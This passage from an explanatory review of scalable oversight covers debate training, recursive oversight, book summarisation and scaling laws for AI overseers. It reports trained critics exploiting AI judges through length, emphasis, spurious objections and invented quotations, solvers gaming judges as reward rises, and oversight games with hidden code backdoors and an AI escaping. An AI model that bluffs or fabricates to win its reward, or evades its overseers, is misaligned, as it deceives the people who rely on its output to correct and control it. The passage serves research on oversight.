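Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and verified answers, though the gain was only two percentage points. The larger benefit came later in training, when accuracy with the judge alone fell from its peak while the reward kept rising, but accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is more useful than the two-point gain alone would make it.

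The critic had a limit of between 50 and 150 words. Without one, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers acknowledge, though, that a limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

Instructing the critic to be fair had little effect. Under one prompt, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward depended on the solver losing. It learned to point out steps the solver had actually skipped, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble over the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority of votes.

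In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, often inventing quotations or claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to the level that the stronger judge had reached with a critic, even though the solver's replies also contained capital letters and accusations. Extra rounds may therefore matter most for weak judges.

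Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to train debaters on maths problems and got a less reassuring result. According to the DeepMind team, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. The team suggests that the problems were too easy, because the model could solve and judge most of them at the start, and notes that Wells and colleagues had limited the model's reasoning to compensate.

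That explanation is plausible but untested, because the two projects also differed in their models and training methods. Both projects found that a critic rewarded for winning will exploit the judge if it can, but they differed on whether the solver still improves.

The DeepMind team also tried two remedies without a critic. In the first, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one, much as raters do in RLHF. The solver learned to exploit the judge sooner than when the judge saw a single solution. In the second, the solver had to set out its work in numbered steps, which lowered peak accuracy and didn't prevent the later decline. Neither result shows what would happen with human raters, but comparing two answers doesn't by itself stop a solver from exploiting the judge.

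### What carries over to lay judges

A lay rater judging the antibiotic question easily meets one of Elasky and colleagues' two conditions, because a current model almost certainly knows more pharmacology than the rater. The other condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims, which the rater will often fail to do. The AI judges could check claims by working through a puzzle or tracing a program. A rater can check a claim if the critic points to a line in a leaflet, but not if the critic describes an unfamiliar enzyme.

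The judge in the DeepMind experiment was also far from a layperson. It could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own, roughly as many as the model it was judging could at the start of training. The weakened version is a closer comparison, and there the critic won with invented quotations. A human judge could catch those by looking them up or by using software that certifies quotations, as in the hidden-story experiments. Nobody can certify a claim about an enzyme's function this way unless a trusted source already states it.

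Word limits probably make sense for human judges too. Of the four changes Liu and colleagues tested, extra length had the largest estimated effect, though that estimate was not significant on its own. They instructed their debaters to use these techniques and left open whether models would learn them in training. The DeepMind critic learned to use extra length, bold type and emphatic language when the judge rewarded them. That judge was a model, so we don't know which techniques people would reward most.

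None of these training experiments used lay people's verdicts as the reward, so the effect of such verdicts on a model has to be inferred from the formulas given earlier. If people chose the right answer after a debate 57.6% of the time on every question, training with β = 0.5 would multiply the model's odds of giving the right answer rather than the wrong one by about 1.8. But in the detective story where only 29% of judges were right, the same training would multiply the odds of naming the innocent suspect rather than the guilty one by about six.

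## Recursive oversight: splitting judgements into easier ones

Recursive oversight divides a hard judgement into easier ones, divides those again if they are still too hard, and combines the results. A debate, by contrast, takes the judge down one line of argument to a single disputed point. In recursive oversight, models do much of the intermediate work, and people judge the pieces that are small enough for them. In experiments this has greatly reduced how much people have to read, but there is much less evidence that it can make up for knowledge they lack.

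### Who judges what

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by asking a model easier ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. The person reads a question and asks a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the model answers the smaller question. The person asks a few more in the same way.
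3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains the model to give the combined answer directly.

The improved model then helps the person with slightly harder questions. At first the model answers at random, so it begins by learning what the person can answer alone. Nobody checks the final answers against an answer key. The person's standards affect training only through which smaller questions they ask and how they combine the answers. A lay person would therefore still need to know what to ask about a drug interaction and what the replies together imply. To save labour, a second model learns to imitate the person and produces the training data.

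Recursive reward modelling keeps the reward model of ordinary RLHF but adds AI assistants to help the rater. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggest first training a model on tasks that people can judge unaided, then using it to help people judge the next model on a harder task, and so on. For instance, people rating a model that writes fantasy novels could have assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. People still give the ratings, but as the tasks get harder they rely more on the assistants' reports and less on their own reading.

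In recursive critique, someone compares two answers to a question and explains which is right. Someone else then compares two of these critiques, and this can continue with critiques of critiques. Models can fill the lower levels while a lay person, who can see all the earlier text, judges at the top. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, argue that judging a critique is easier than writing one, because the critique already identifies the steps that matter.

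These methods all assume that judging is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues allow for exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as giving it. They argue that the assumption holds if the person also wants an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But judging an explanation can be easier than writing one and still be too hard for a lay rater, as it often was for the graduates in Palod and colleagues' study.

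### The antibiotic question in parts

Suppose the correct account of the drug interaction also cites the antibiotic's leaflet and recommends a lower dose of the blood thinner. A rater could split the question "Is this explanation correct?" as follows:

| Subject | Smaller question | Can a lay rater judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | Does the antibiotic slow the enzyme or speed it up? | Only by looking it up in a trusted source |
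| Enzyme | Is this enzyme the main way the blood thinner leaves the body? | Only by looking it up in a trusted source |
| Enzyme | If both of these are as the answer claims, would the blood thinner build up? | Yes, by following the reasoning |
| Dose | Does the recommended dose match the leaflet? | Yes, by comparing two numbers |
| Dose | Is that dose right for this patient, who has weak kidneys? | No, this needs an expert |
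| Source | Does the leaflet contain the warning that the answer cites? | Yes, by finding the passage |
| Source | Has later research overtaken the leaflet? | No, this needs an expert |
| Whole answer | Is anything important missing? | No, this needs an expert |

As with a marking guide, a pharmacist can settle the enzyme question once, and lay raters can reuse the result. But the parts aren't equally important. The false account could cite the leaflet accurately, give the right dose and pass most of the other checks. If a developer rewarded answers by the number of checks they passed, the false account would score nearly as well as the true one.

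Choosing the questions for the list is also a judgement. Someone who doesn't know that drugs can leave the body by several routes won't think to ask which is the main one. Leike and colleagues point out that the list has to be exhaustive, because training can push any neglected aspect of the work in an arbitrary direction. If no question covered omissions, for example, a model could leave out the need for a blood test without losing reward. They suggest that one model could propose the list and another could look for gaps in it. A lay rater would then have to decide whether a suggested gap matters, which may again require knowledge of pharmacology.

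### How errors add up

Suppose a verdict depends on 20 judgements, and a rater gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

For a 90% chance, the rater would have to be right about 99.5% of the time on each.

Asking more people helps if their mistakes are independent. When three such raters vote on each part, the majority is right with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.99275, and all 20 majorities are right with probability about 0.86. If the three raters always make the same mistakes, that probability stays at 0.36.

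A mistake about one part doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. Suppose the single rater accepts an explanation only if all 20 parts seem true. The rater will accept 36% of correct explanations, but will accept an explanation with one false part only about 2% of the time (0.05 × 0.95¹⁹), because the rater has to miss the false part and also pass the other 19. Independent mistakes therefore make this procedure too strict rather than too lax, and in training, rejecting good answers often does less harm than accepting bad ones.

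Lay raters probably make a different pattern of mistakes. Suppose they accept 99% of true parts, but the false part is a plausible claim about the enzyme, which they accept 70% of the time. They will then accept 82% of correct explanations and 58% of wrong ones. Yet even in the wrong explanations, they judge nearly 96% of the individual parts correctly. A developer who measured only their average accuracy on the parts would think the method was working well.

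Errors can also pass from one generation of models to the next. Leike and colleagues leave open whether these errors would grow or whether developers could reduce them, for instance by training models to look for earlier mistakes. Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on simple computing tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network. Working with the model on a problem that needed one more split was slightly less accurate than using the model alone on the easier problem, because the harder problem required several correct answers from the model.

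A short program took the person's place in these experiments. It returned a question mark when the model's answers were inconsistent, which stopped some errors from spreading. The models learned the tasks almost as fast as models trained on correct answers, and they needed tens of thousands of example splits rather than tens of millions of correct answers. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, a program did the splitting, so the results don't show whether people can usefully split real questions.

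### Summarising a book in pieces

People did judge the pieces in an early OpenAI project. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels by cutting each book into short passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. At each stage, people rated a summary only against the text the model had just read, either a passage or a string of earlier summaries. They didn't have to read the book, which would have made each rating more than 50 times as expensive.

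Wu and colleagues tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020 that were not in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries. They gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, and more than 15% a 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same marks but were clearly better on average. The model's summaries of whole books also got lower marks than its work at any single stage, which the researchers attribute to errors building up from stage to stage.

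Some errors were invisible at the stage where the model made them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model summarised this as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted a dance. A rater who saw only the passage would have had little reason to object. Wu and colleagues also worry about themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment, because each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary. The same could happen with medical advice if several facts about a patient, each harmless alone, together made a drug dangerous.

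Splitting makes some errors easier to trace. If the final summary contains an odd claim, a person can follow it back through the earlier summaries to the original passage.

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested a similar idea without machine learning. Participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Without splitting, people were no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Splitting the arguments into one or two levels gave better results across a range of settings, though Ought describes the analysis as exploratory and notes limitations in the method. In both projects, people lacked the full text, not specialist knowledge, so the results give little evidence about questions that need an expert.

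### People judging critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full time labelling data, and gave them multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams in subjects they found difficult. In the first experiments, people wrote all the answers and critiques. On school maths, participants were right 66% of the time when they answered alone, 83% when they compared two people's answers, and 91% when they compared two critiques of those answers. Adding another level of critique raised this to 94%.

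However, each level uses more people's work, so the researchers compared one critique of critiques with a majority vote among three ordinary critiques, which takes a similar amount of effort. Across five tests, the extra level was better by at most four percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64, and on one test it made no difference. Much of the improvement may therefore come from combining several people's judgements.

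The researchers then had a small and a large version of Qwen2.5, an AI model from 2024, write the answers and critiques, while people judged at the top level. The questions covered harder school maths and reading passages from an exam for students of English. Participants working alone did worse on them than the models did.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Maths, small model | Maths, large model | English, small model | English, large model |
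|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 44% | 44% | 34% | 34% |
| Model alone | 46% | 63% | 52% | 66% |
| Person judging two answers | 53% | 69% | 59% | 67% |
| Person judging two critiques | 56% | 70% | 67% | 64% |
| Person judging two critiques of critiques | 55% | 66% | 64% | 72% |

People who saw the models' work nearly always did better than people alone or the model alone. Most of the gain over working alone came from seeing the two answers. Going from critiques to critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four columns and raised it in the other. If these tests also had 64 questions, as the percentages suggest, the changes from one level to the next are only one to five questions. These results provide no good evidence that the highest level helps. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that one critique gave AI judges nearly all the benefit of a full debate.

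The selection of questions also made the task easier. The researchers left out any question that the model always got right or always got wrong, so there were no questions on which every answer shared the same mistake. Such questions are harder to judge because a person sees no conflicting answers to suggest that something needs checking.

In tests where AI models did all the judging and both of the original answers were wrong, one model found the right answer in its critique 14% of the time and another only 1% of the time. At the highest level, when both of the inputs being compared were wrong, the figures were 3% and 1%. These were fairly small models from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But if both answers gave the same false account of the antibiotic, a lay rater reading critiques like these would rarely learn of the error.

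### Overseeing much more capable models

The methods also depend on how far apart the overseer and the model are. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having AI models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to evade oversight. They gave each model separate scores for overseeing (O) and evading (E) on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer's chance of success is

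1 / (1 + 10^((E − O)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. An overseer that scores 400 points below its opponent succeeds about 9% of the time.

The researchers also gave each model a score for general ability and estimated how skill in each game rises with it. They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then became the overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps for each game, they got these results:

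| Game | Overseer's task | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The chances generally fall further as the gap grows. Debate's much higher chances don't show that it is much safer than the other games, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the others. The more useful finding is that, on three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

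Adding intermediate models doesn't always help. Suppose that skill rises point for point with general ability, and that in some game the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. Against a model that is 400 points more capable, the advantage disappears and the overseer succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, the overall chance falls to 56%, because each smaller step is more likely to succeed but more steps have to succeed. If the overseer starts with no advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps both succeed 6% of the time.

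Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for multiple steps by assuming that failures are independent. They note that real failures could be linked, which might make the results better or worse. Their measure of general ability comes from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answers they prefer, so it may partly reflect popularity. All the overseers were AI models, so the percentages don't measure how well a lay person would do. In such a chain, a person would directly oversee only the weakest model and would have to trust the rest.

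### When a part is as hard as the whole

The main objection to recursive oversight is that some of the smaller questions may be as hard to judge as the original. Bowkis and colleagues raise this objection for research into whether a new AI model is secretly scheming. One smaller question might be how much an experiment on a different model reveals about the new one. Experts could disagree about that, and a mistake could invalidate any conclusion that relies on the experiment. In the antibiotic case, the equivalent is whether the dose is right for a patient with weak kidneys. Splitting the question separates the dose from the other issues but doesn't make it easier for a lay rater to judge.

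Bowkis and colleagues reply that splitting is still useful as long as people can judge each part correctly more easily than the whole, though how often this is true is an open question. But the parts have to be much easier. Suppose half of all explanations are correct and the rest contain one false part out of five. A rater who judges each part correctly 80% of the time, and accepts an explanation only if all five parts seem true, reaches the right verdict 62% of the time. That is hardly better than a rater who is right about whole explanations 60% of the time. If the rater were right about each part 95% of the time, the verdict would be right 87% of the time.

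People also have to combine the parts correctly. This is simple when logic connects them. For example, if the enzyme clears the blood thinner and the antibiotic slows the enzyme, the blood thinner builds up. It is harder when each part is uncertain and the uncertainties are linked. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. They argue that no existing method, including debate, combines such parts satisfactorily.

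If a model selected a few key papers, people would have less to combine, but they would have to trust the model's selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a model could instead produce a few new studies designed to capture the findings of the larger body of research. Developers could score these studies by how well a second model predicts the original conclusions from them. This would test whether the new studies preserve those conclusions, but not whether the conclusions are right.

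Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether splitting helps non-experts with experiments much like sandwiching, including some on tasks where uncertainty about one part is linked to uncertainty about another. The antibiotic question would suit such a test because a pharmacist could mark every part as well as the final verdict. Researchers could then see whether lay raters went wrong on the enzyme, on the dose, or only when they put the parts together.
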